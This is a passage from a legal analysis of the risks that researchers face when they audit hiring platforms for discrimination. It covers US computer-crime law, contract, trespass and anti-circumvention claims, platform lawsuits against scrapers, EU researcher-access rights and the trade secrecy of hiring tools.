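In June 2016 four academics and First Look Media Works, a non-profit journalism group, sued the federal government over this reading, with the ACLU representing them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the case in 2018 as *Sandvig v. Sessions* and in 2020, under a new attorney general, as *Sandvig v. Barr*. By 2020 the only plaintiffs who still had claims before the court were Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University. Wilson had worked on the résumé-search study by Le Chen and colleagues, and Mislove on the Facebook advert experiments by Ali and colleagues.

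The researchers planned to post fictitious jobseekers and vacancies on sites including LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo, then check whether race, sex or age affected how the candidates ranked for the jobs. They would pay any fee a site charged and state in every profile and job advert that it was not real. This label would have little effect on the test if the ranking software ignored it, but it would ruin a study of how recruiters respond. The researchers admitted that the plan would break the sites' terms.

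Nobody had charged the plaintiffs with a crime. Without a lawsuit, though, they could find out whether the law covered their plan only by carrying it out and risking prosecution, and Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to that risk. American courts allow a suit before any charges are filed if the plaintiff faces a credible threat of prosecution for conduct that the Constitution arguably protects. The Justice Department said there was no such threat and pointed to its guidance cautioning prosecutors against charges based on terms of service. It had released its 2014 charging guidelines only because of this lawsuit, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016).

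Judge John Bates found the threat of prosecution credible. The Justice Department would not rule out charges, and the head of its computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible". Prosecutors had also brought such a case before, in *United States v. Drew*, where they charged a woman over a fake MySpace profile. She was acquitted only because a judge ruled in 2009 that breaking a site's terms alone was not enough to convict her.

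In March 2018 Bates dismissed the plaintiffs' five constitutional claims, except for Wilson and Mislove's argument that punishing their planned research would violate their freedom of speech. At that stage he thought the CFAA might well cover the research.

On 27 March 2020 Bates decided that breaking a website's terms would not violate the statute, so he did not rule on the free-speech argument. For much of the case both sides had assumed that it would, since the researchers' constitutional claim depended on it. Bates divided the internet into public pages, which anyone may visit, and private ones, which a site closes off with a "permission requirement". The Justice Department argued that a home-page notice making further access conditional on a single term would be enough to close off a site. Bates rejected this because terms are long, change often and give people poor warning of what is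 criminal. He also objected to letting website owners decide what counts as a crime. He found the statute ambiguous, and courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour (the "rule of lenity"), especially when the broader reading might be unconstitutional.

In Bates's view, people access a computer without authorization only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that checks who they are. Wilson and Mislove would log in with usernames and passwords they had created for their test accounts, so they would not be bypassing a gate. He applied much the same reasoning to the phrase "exceeds authorized access".

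The decision gives auditors limited protection. Other courts may find a district court's reading persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The federal appeals court in Boston, where Wilson and Mislove work, suggested in 2003 that a site could create CFAA liability by stating exactly which access it forbids, even if it doesn't require a password. Because Bates dismissed the case as moot, the researchers got no order against prosecutors, and the First Amendment question remains undecided.

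Bates also did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter, in which a company tells someone to stop, can make later visits to public pages unauthorized access. He also left open whether a researcher may give a site false or borrowed business details to get into a private area. Wilson had used a business's borrowed information on CareerBuilder in 2016, but he and Mislove told the court that their future studies would not involve this.

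Law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, asks what limits a user's permission behind a login screen if the site's terms do not. He would not have volunteered for the research team even after the ruling, at least without the target sites' cooperation.

### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

The Supreme Court interpreted the same provision in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up licence-plate information for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access.

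Justice Barrett's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance", which meant that breaking any condition of use could be a crime. Barrett took it to mean "by using the computer". On her reading, someone who is allowed into a folder doesn't violate the CFAA by taking information from it for a forbidden purpose, but does violate it by taking information from a folder that is off limits. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose and enters it for another, which can be trespass.

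The Van Buren ruling directly helps an auditor who holds a genuine recruiter's account and uses the site's search engine for research instead of hiring, because Van Buren also had authorized access and used it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps less with false identities, because a site can argue that it never authorized access for a person who does not exist.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, is puzzled by this because the case was about a policy. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a technological test, points out that the next footnote links authorization to checking a user's credentials. On Kerr's reading, lower courts must now distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps".

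According to the Congressional Research Service, one possible reading of the footnote is that a written rule can make access unauthorized if it bans access to something altogether. Under this reading, an employee who plays solitaire at work against a rule on business use would not be committing a crime, but one who opens a "games" folder that the employer has put off limits might be. On a job site, a ban on false names resembles the first rule, while a ban on any access to the candidate database by scripts looks more like the second. The Research Service adds that many passages in the opinion seem to contradict this reading.

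### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

hiQ Labs, a data company, brought the main case about scraping public profiles, which have no access barrier. It sold "people analytics" built from LinkedIn members' public profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter threatening a CFAA claim. hiQ sued, and in August 2017 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

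The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld the order in 2019. It reasoned that a ban on access "without authorization" implies that people ordinarily need permission, which they don't on a page open to everyone. It also worried about giving companies like LinkedIn control over who may collect public data. In June 2021 the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, holding that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether scraping public profiles was lawful under the CFAA even after LinkedIn revoked hiQ's access and blocked it. That is the standard for a temporary order, so the court never gave a final judgment on hiQ's conduct.

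hiQ then lost on other grounds, as Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, recounts. The trial court lifted the injunction in August 2022. In November it ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, though hiQ could still argue that LinkedIn had known about the scraping and tolerated it. hiQ had no such way out for its contractors, whom it had paid to log in to LinkedIn through false accounts and check its data. On 8 December 2022 the court approved a settlement that permanently barred hiQ, by then defunct, from scraping LinkedIn.

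LinkedIn called this a "final, decisive victory", but the settlement bound only the two companies and left the Ninth Circuit's ruling on public pages intact, as Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About...* explains. The law firm thinks collecting public data is very unlikely to violate the CFAA if the scraper has not agreed to refrain. It considers creating fake accounts to collect data behind a login riskier, and potentially a CFAA violation, although *Sandvig* suggests otherwise. Many audits need such data because recruiters' searches usually require a login.

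### Accounts that belong to someone else

Instead of inventing jobseekers, an auditor can ask real ones to share what they see. Their consent may not be enough if the auditor's own system logs in to their accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The letter was decisive because the court said that breaking a site's terms, "without more", does not violate the statute. The accounts were also behind passwords, unlike the public profiles that hiQ scraped.

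In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit limited the reach of *Power Ventures*. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that shops in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a trial judge relied on *Power Ventures* to bar the assistant in March. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The appeals court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and it lifted the ban. The Ninth Circuit left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

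The legal risk of an audit could therefore depend heavily on the design of the tool. If volunteers run a browser extension that sends researchers a copy of what appears on their screens, the researchers can argue that they access nothing. That argument is much weaker if the researchers' server logs in with the volunteers' passwords. The ruling does not help an auditor who uses an AI agent with a test account, because the auditor is then the user.

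McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court's opinion is narrow and does not overrule *Power Ventures*. The case is also at a preliminary stage. In a comment on the post, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the customers. Auditors should consider this question before recruiting volunteers.

### The federal charging policy

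In May 2022 the Justice Department replaced its 2014 guidelines with a policy that all federal prosecutors must follow. The policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (section 9-48.000 of the department's manual), lists "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" among the acts that might break a contract. The department will not argue that such a breach automatically ends the user's authorization and makes later visits a crime.

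The policy's protection for people who break a public website's terms extends to sites that offer free or paid registration "without human intervention", but it may not cover a product for recruiters that a salesperson sells only after checking the buyer's business. The policy also tells prosecutors not to charge "good-faith security research", but it defines this as work on security flaws, so most discrimination audits would not qualify.

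The Justice Department will treat people as unauthorized once they have received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter. It makes no exception for public pages, which is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2022 ruling in *hiQ*. Prosecutors must also prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorized, and may use a site's technical blocks as evidence of that knowledge even if the blocks did not work.

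The policy still appears to be in force. The manual included it in May 2026, marked "updated May 2022", and no later change has come to light. The Department of Justice has archived its 2022 press release with a warning that it may be outdated, so the manual is the better source. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights, and companies can still bring civil claims under the CFAA. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a future policy could apply to a study carried out today.

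### The risk of each act

States have their own computer-crime laws, and the federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. California's statute defines access more broadly than the CFAA, to include causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The Ninth Circuit also rejected Amazon's claim against Perplexity under that statute, because it applies only to the person who causes the unauthorized access. But California's courts have final authority over the statute's meaning, and an auditor needs to check the law of each state involved.

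In the table, "risk" means the chance that a court would find a CFAA violation. It does not measure the chance of prosecution, which depends partly on the charging policy.

| Act | CFAA risk | Settled or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages by script | Low | Largely settled in the Ninth Circuit since 2022; no Supreme Court ruling |
| Continuing on public pages after a cease-and-desist letter | Low in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | Unsettled; the charging policy treats a clear letter as ending permission |
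| Continuing behind a login after such a letter | High | *Power Ventures* and the charging policy both point to a violation |
| Logging in to one's own genuine account for research | Low | *Van Buren* settles that a forbidden purpose is not enough; terms that ban access to whole areas are unsettled |
| Inventing an applicant | Low to moderate | *Sandvig* and the charging policy favour the auditor; unsettled in the appeals courts |
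| Inventing an employer | Low to moderate if anyone can register; uncertain if the site checks the business | *Sandvig* left false and borrowed business details open |
| Using a volunteer's account with consent | Lower if the tool runs on the volunteer's computer, higher if the auditor's server logs in | Unsettled, and very dependent on the facts |
| Getting past a password or into another person's account without permission | High | Settled: this is the conduct the CFAA targets |
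| Any of these acts under state law | Outside the CFAA; varies by state | Often unsettled; federal readings do not bind state courts interpreting their own laws |

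## Civil claims and account bans against people who scrape

A job site can try to stop an audit without a prosecutor by closing the auditor's accounts, blocking the auditor's computers or suing. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in a May 2026 overview that *Van Buren* and *hiQ* narrowed the CFAA so much that contract became the main legal tool against people who scrape public pages. Copyright law then became an obstacle to some contract claims, and in October 2025 Reddit brought a claim under Section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Google and several YouTube creators soon made similar claims. ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) raises the possibility that Section 1201 is the "CFAA by Another Name", because suits under both laws focus on how the scraper gained access.

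### Breach of a site's terms

A site can sue a scraper for breach of contract only if the scraper agreed to its terms. According to Ropes & Gray, courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by ticking a box or clicking a button. They are reluctant to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which supposedly bind anyone who browses the site, unless the visitor knew or should have known about them. Opening a test account nearly always involves clicking to accept the terms, so an auditor who uses one has probably agreed to the ban on such accounts. A researcher whose script reads public adverts without logging in may not have agreed to any terms, but that can change if the site writes to the researcher about them. McCarthy's *After hiQ Labs, Is Scraping Public Data Legal?* cites a line of cases following *Register.com v. Verio*, in which scrapers who knew a site's terms and kept visiting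 were liable for breach.

*Meta v. Bright Data* concerned a scraper that had accepted Meta's terms but collected data while logged out. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping services, had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and closed them before Meta sued. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. He read Meta's terms as governing what account holders do when they use the service, so someone who reads public pages while logged out is in the same position as a visitor who never had an account. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected anything from behind a login. Chen also rejected Meta's argument that the promise not to scrape still applied after the accounts were closed. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month and did not appeal.

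The ruling interprets one company's terms, which the company can change. Meta has since extended its ban to automated collection by people who are not logged in. Alex Reese, a lawyer whose firm once represented hiQ, points out in Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025) that nobody has settled whether LinkedIn's terms still bind its members when they are logged out. This matters to auditors because almost anyone who studies hiring has a LinkedIn account.

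In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), Judge William Alsup of the same court gave scrapers a defence that can work even if they agreed to the terms. People who post on X keep the copyright in their posts, and the non-exclusive licence they give X does not include the right to stop others from copying. That right stays with the users and is limited by fair use, which allows some copying without permission. X was using its contract to forbid copying that users might welcome or the law might allow. Alsup concluded that enforcing the contract would let X "entrench its own private copyright system", so federal copyright law displaced (or "preempted") the claim.

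Alsup later let X file a narrower complaint about the strain on its servers. No appeals court appears to have reviewed his reasoning on copyright. Other trial judges are free to disagree, and one did when deciding whether Reddit's suit against the AI company Anthropic belonged in state or federal court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that the judge found none of Reddit's state-law claims preempted, including those for breach of contract and trespass.

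Even if Alsup is right, his reasoning protects copying better than it protects test accounts. Employers write job adverts and members write their profiles, so a job site that forbids copying them is in much the same position as X. But a promise not to register under a false name has nothing to do with copying, so copyright law is unlikely to displace it.

An auditor who breaks a site's terms by scraping may owe little, because contract damages compensate for loss and a small audit causes hardly any. Some sites try to avoid that limit by fixing the amount of damages in their terms. X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond the first million. Even when damages would be small, a site can ask for an injunction, and defending the case may cost more than the study.

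### Trespass to computers

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's property, and courts have applied it to servers since the 1990s. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge barred Bidder's Edge from scraping eBay's auction listings. The company was sending about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of the requests eBay received. That load was small, but the judge feared that others would do the same. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required actual or threatened harm to the computer system itself. X's trespass claim against Bright Data failed at first because X had not plausibly alleged such harm.

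Most audits are far below this level. A script that reads 2,000 adverts a day makes one request every 43 seconds, a fiftieth of the Bidder's Edge rate. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports Google's allegation that the data company SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated queries a day. Slow collection is therefore a good defence against a trespass claim, but it can weaken the evidence. If a ranking takes two weeks to collect, the site may change the ranking or the candidates in the meantime, and the auditor can mistake that change for a difference between groups.

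### Two rulings on Section 1201

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to deter the piracy of films, e-books and software. It forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and also forbids supplying tools or services for doing so. A plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving any loss. If each page request counted as an act, an auditor who collected 50,000 pages could owe at least $10 million. SerpApi applied the $200 minimum to Google's figures and calculated damages of $7.06 trillion.

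Two 2026 cases against SerpApi concern SearchGuard, a system Google launched in January 2025 to keep bots out of its search results. Google sued SerpApi for getting past it. Reddit sued SerpApi and one of its customers, the AI search company Perplexity, because Google's search results include excerpts from Reddit posts.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims on 20 July for two reasons (PPC Land, 2026). First, a barrier in front of a page that contains nothing copyrighted does not guard a copyrighted work. Most search results are links and short pieces of text, and Google had said only that some pages "may contain some copyrighted content", such as a licensed picture. Google cannot refile this part of the case. Second, for pages that do contain copyrighted content, the barrier must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had given no details of its licences.

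Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August, which PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) describes as rebuilt around owners' permission. On 9 November Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources of permission that Google offered: its Reddit licence, agreements with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that she did not rule the scraping lawful. The judge gave Google until 30 November to amend again, after which the dismissal would become final. The docket for case 4:25-cv-10826 will show whether Google did so.

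In New York, Reddit won most of the same arguments on 31 July. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that the court thought excerpts of several sentences could be creative enough for copyright. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages anyone can read, but the court compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house only to residents. The court also held that copyright owners need only authorize access controls in general, not SearchGuard in particular, and that Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google plausibly gave that authorization.

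| Question | *Google v. SerpApi* | *Reddit v. SerpApi* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | Southern District of New York |
| Result | Dismissed in July and again in November 2026 | Main claims go ahead, July 2026 |
| Can someone who owns no copyright sue? | Yes, if the violation injured them | Yes, if the violation injured them |
| Do the pages contain copyrighted work? | Many do not, and the barrier is no lock for those | Plausibly, in excerpts of several sentences |
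| Did the owners authorize the barrier? | Google has not shown it | Plausibly, through Reddit's agreements |
| Can getting past a bot check be circumvention? | Yes | Yes |

The New York court attributed the difference to the detail in the complaints, since Reddit had described specific contract terms and Google at that stage had not. That explained less of the difference after November, when Google relied on the Reddit licence and still lost. Both courts decided only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so neither has found that SerpApi broke the law. *Yout v. RIAA*, an appeal that could clarify what counts as an access control in New York, was still undecided in February 2026, two years after it was argued.

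### Adverts and profiles behind a bot check

Neither ruling affects a researcher who reads public adverts on a site with no technical barrier. A written request to bots, such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants them to avoid, does not count as a barrier. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that the New York judge in that case held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention.

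If there is a barrier, it matters whether the content behind it can be copyrighted. Job titles, employers, locations and pay are facts, which nobody can copyright, so Gonzalez Rogers's first reason would protect someone collecting a bare list of vacancies. But full adverts usually run to several paragraphs, as do the "about" sections of many profiles, and under the New York court's approach both could qualify for copyright. Copying only the job title from such a page would do little to protect an auditor, because Section 1201 covers access to the page, not what the visitor copies from it.

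A job site can also meet the permission requirement more easily than Google could. Google needed authority from people whose work it had licensed through other companies. A job site deals directly with the employers and members who write the text, and can put the authorization into its terms. A site that did so could probably get a Section 1201 claim past a motion to dismiss in New York, and perhaps in California.

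Courts also disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it has no connection with copyright infringement. The New York court left the question open. The Ninth Circuit does not require a connection, but elsewhere an auditor could argue that copying for research is fair use and so not infringement. Until appeals courts settle this, a cautious auditor would stop automated collection at a bot check and seek the data behind it by asking for permission, using an official data feed or recruiting volunteers. The auditor should report which pages remained out of reach, since the sites or searches behind barriers may differ from the rest.

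### The exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions to the ban on bypassing digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress adopts those it recommends. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass locks on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting such work.

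The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important but found that Section 1201 was not preventing it. The researchers' evidence was about account suspensions, usage limits and terms of service, which an exemption would leave in place. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the SerpApi cases have weakened it. Two federal judges have since accepted that getting past a bot check can be circumvention, so researchers who collect web data can now point to a risk under Section 1201. The next exemptions are due in October 2027, and the Copyright Office lists the petitions on its page for the tenth triennial proceeding. Even if a petition succeeded, the exemption would cover the person who bypasses an access control but not anyone who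 supplies the tool, so research groups could not safely share their software. Sites could also still sue for breach of contract or close accounts.

### Who gets sued

No company appears to have sued a researcher or journalist over data from a job site. Companies may have used warning letters or private settlements instead, which are often never made public. The best-documented disputes with researchers involve social media, and most ended without a lawsuit.

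In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University launched the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook sent the team a cease-and-desist letter that October and closed its members' accounts in August 2021, which also cut them off from Facebook research tools they used for other projects. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days after the closures, a Commission official wrote that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Collecting data through volunteers looks relatively safe under the CFAA, but it did not protect the researchers' accounts.

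AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, used a similar extension to study which posts Instagram favoured. It closed the project in July 2021 after Facebook raised the possibility of "more formal engagement", which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat to sue.

X went further in July 2023 and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts for its research on hate speech. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that even if the scraping had broken X's terms, the losses came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH published. He relied on a California law that protects speakers from suits of this kind to strike out the contract claim. X appealed.

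Breyer's decision would help an auditor whose findings embarrass a job site, because the site could not easily recover damages for lost customers by suing over the scraping. The decision would help less if the site claimed only the cost of removing test accounts. Many states also protect speakers less than California does.

LinkedIn's recent suits target data companies. It sued Proxycurl, which closed in July 2025 and whose chief executive put its revenue at $10 million. In October 2025 it sued ProAPIs, which it accuses of creating millions of fake accounts and selling profile data for thousands of dollars a month. By December the two sides were discussing an early resolution. Auditors who set up a few dozen test accounts to measure bias differ from these companies in scale and purpose, but they make the same promise not to create fake accounts when they accept LinkedIn's terms.

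LinkedIn can disrupt such an audit without going to court, by restricting the fake accounts it uses. In the Proxycurl case, LinkedIn's lawyers said that its defences generally detect and restrict fake accounts within about a day, which is a serious problem for a test that has to repeat searches over a week. Removing some kinds of profile faster than others can also distort the comparison between groups, so an auditor should report how many accounts the site closed in each group.

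### Whether fear stops studies

A legal threat clearly ended the AlgorithmWatch project. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research gathered broader evidence in September 2023, two months after X sued CCDH, by surveying 167 researchers for Reuters. Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects on X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, and most feared that X might sue them. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, so it is unclear how many projects would have gone ahead without the legal risk. People whose work had suffered may also have been more likely to respond.

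There is less evidence that fear of civil suits stops audits of hiring. In *Sandvig*, Mislove feared that his students would be criminally prosecuted, rather than sued. Several teams have published audits of job sites and job adverts, and none is known to have been sued over them. But published studies are a biased sample, because projects that university lawyers refuse to approve don't produce papers. Fear of suits very probably stops some hiring audits, but nobody has measured how many.

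### The platforms' case

People put their careers online so that recruiters can find them, and they may later want to change or remove what they wrote. A site can make those changes on its own pages but not in copies that others have scraped. The New York court took this concern seriously in Reddit's case, noting that being able to delete a post lets people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health. On a professional network, people can lose their jobs because of scraped data. One product that hiQ sold to employers predicted which employees were likely to leave.

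Collecting data can put users' privacy at risk even when it is described as research. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty in a wider privacy case. A platform that admits anyone who claims to be a researcher could be blamed for a similar leak, and it usually cannot tell from the traffic whether a fake account is run by an auditor or a data broker. Fake vacancies also waste real applicants' time.

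Companies also pay to run and defend their sites. Google says SearchGuard took tens of thousands of person-hours to build. Google's licence for Reddit's content reportedly costs about $60 million a year, and buyers have less reason to pay if a reseller can supply the same material cheaply. DeLaine Prado (2025), explaining Google's suit in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, argues that such scraping overrides websites' and rights holders' choices about who should have access. Reddit (2025) makes a similar complaint about "industrial-scale" circumvention.

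Resale and server load are weak arguments against a slow audit that publishes only totals. Privacy is a stronger argument, especially against audits of candidate rankings, where the auditor stores names and careers and guesses each person's sex or race without asking. It is a weak argument against audits of job adverts, which contain few personal details and which employers want people to see. Critics also doubt the platforms' motives for raising privacy, although a leak can harm members whatever those motives are. LinkedIn's privacy policy lets it use profile data to develop products and train AI, and the law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Government it was unclear whether LinkedIn cared more about its members' privacy or its business advantage.

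### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in a statute, that researchers who follow certain rules will not face legal action. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook for one in 2018. The proposal would have let journalists and researchers scrape public information and use temporary test accounts for projects in the public interest, provided they protected the data and did not sell it. Facebook did not adopt it. The Institute later proposed a similar federal law. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which also included legal protection for research on platforms, in 2022 and 2023, but neither version passed.

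In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Under the technical commitment, either independent reviewers would approve projects in advance or suspended researchers would get a fair appeal. Vendors of hiring tools could offer the same terms.

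Conditions on how scraped data is stored, deleted and resold would address much of the platforms' privacy objections. Deciding who qualifies for legal protection is harder. Companies can exclude their critics if they make the decision themselves. Protecting anyone who claims a research purpose will lead data brokers to make that claim too. Approval by an independent body deals with both problems, but it takes time and may alert the company that a test is coming.

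### Researcher access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include LinkedIn. Researchers, including non-profit groups, can ask the platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025, academics can also apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include effects on the right to non-discrimination, so a study of how LinkedIn ranks men and women could qualify.

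The EU's Digital Services Act can make it unlawful for a platform to ban scraping. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. In the United States, a platform can sue researchers for breaking the same kind of clause.

On smaller sites, research organizations can rely on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It lets them copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, and a contract cannot remove that right. The right does not cover journalists working outside such organizations, and everyone who collects profiles must still comply with data protection law.

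These rights do not cover much of the hiring market. Most job boards fall below the 45-million-user threshold, and a screening tool that an employer runs on its own applicants is not an online platform. An American team could at best use Article 40 to study LinkedIn's effects in Europe, where the candidates, vacancies and perhaps the ranking differ from those in the United States.

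## Trade secrecy and what vendors may withhold

Outsiders can observe little of an employer's hiring tool, so auditors usually have to ask the employer or the vendor for records. Vendors often refuse because they consider the information a trade secret. The legal definition of a trade secret fits some parts of a hiring tool much better than others, and a court can order a vendor to disclose even information that meets it.

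### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court over its misappropriation. The definition, in the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, covers almost any business or technical information, including formulas, compilations and code. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, divides the test into three parts:

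1. The information is secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

Before 2016, the statute required that a trade secret be unknown to "the public." It must now be unknown to people who could profit from the information, so a technique that every vendor knows is not a trade secret, even if no applicant has heard of it.

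The table applies this test to the parts of a hiring tool. A court would decide on evidence about the particular vendor.

| Part of the tool | Fit with the definition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Good | The statute names code, though open-source components are not secret |
| Model weights | Good | A rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it |
| Training data | Good for the whole collection | A compilation can qualify even if other people know the individual items |
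| Feature list | Mixed | An unusual combination may be secret; features that the vendor advertises or the whole industry uses are not |
| Validation studies | Mixed | Detailed methods could help a rival, but vendors often use the results to sell the product |
| Selection rates by group | Doubtful | They reveal almost nothing about how to build a competing tool |

A vendor can lose trade secret protection by disclosing information in its marketing. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez report that HireVue attributed 29% of an applicant's score to facial movements, a figure it could not later call secret. A vendor that builds on a publicly available language model can claim trade secrecy only for what it has added, such as its instructions and scoring criteria, not for the model.

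Selection rates are the most important item for an audit and the hardest to defend as a secret. A vendor would hide an impact ratio of 0.73 mainly because it could put off customers or lead to a lawsuit. The vendor could argue that rivals would profit by quoting the figure in their sales pitches, and the statute does cover value from "disclosure" as well as use. But the rivals would be profiting from the vendor's embarrassment rather than from anything it had developed.

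Trade secret law also leaves room for outside audits. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through "improper means", or by disclosing or using it in breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering is not improper, so an auditor may work out how a tool behaves from its outputs. Posing as a customer to obtain a confidential manual is risky, because misrepresentation counts as improper means. A test account that shows only what every applicant sees is safer under this law, because that material is hardly secret. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, but the ordinary offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, which few auditors have.

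### Licences and non-disclosure agreements

Vendors rely heavily on contracts to keep hiring tools secret. A typical licence lets the employer use the software without seeing its code, and forbids the employer from reverse engineering it or sharing its documentation. A non-disclosure agreement may cover anything the vendor marks as confidential, including selection rates that would probably fail the statutory test for a trade secret. The agreement also helps the vendor meet that test for other material, because it is evidence that the vendor took reasonable measures to keep the material secret.

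Confidentiality agreements bind the people who signed them. An auditor who never signed one doesn't breach it by publishing figures obtained lawfully elsewhere. Persuading an employer's staff to hand over a trade secret is riskier, since trade secret law counts "inducement" of a breach of secrecy as improper means. Auditors who accept inside access usually have to sign an agreement themselves, so a published audit should state whether the vendor could edit the report or veto its publication.

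*Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) looked at the most popular vendors and found that none gave the public access to its algorithms or concrete information about how they reduced bias. An employer that has only a login and a list of scores can't provide either, and its contract with the vendor may even prevent it from sharing the scores.

Public employers have less freedom to promise secrecy. In an open-records ruling, the Texas Attorney General explained that a school district must release information despite a confidentiality agreement unless a legal exception applies. The exception for trade secrets requires "specific factual evidence" that the information is a trade secret. An auditor studying a city or school district can therefore request records under the state's open-records law and challenge a refusal that relies only on the contract.

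### What a whistleblower may disclose

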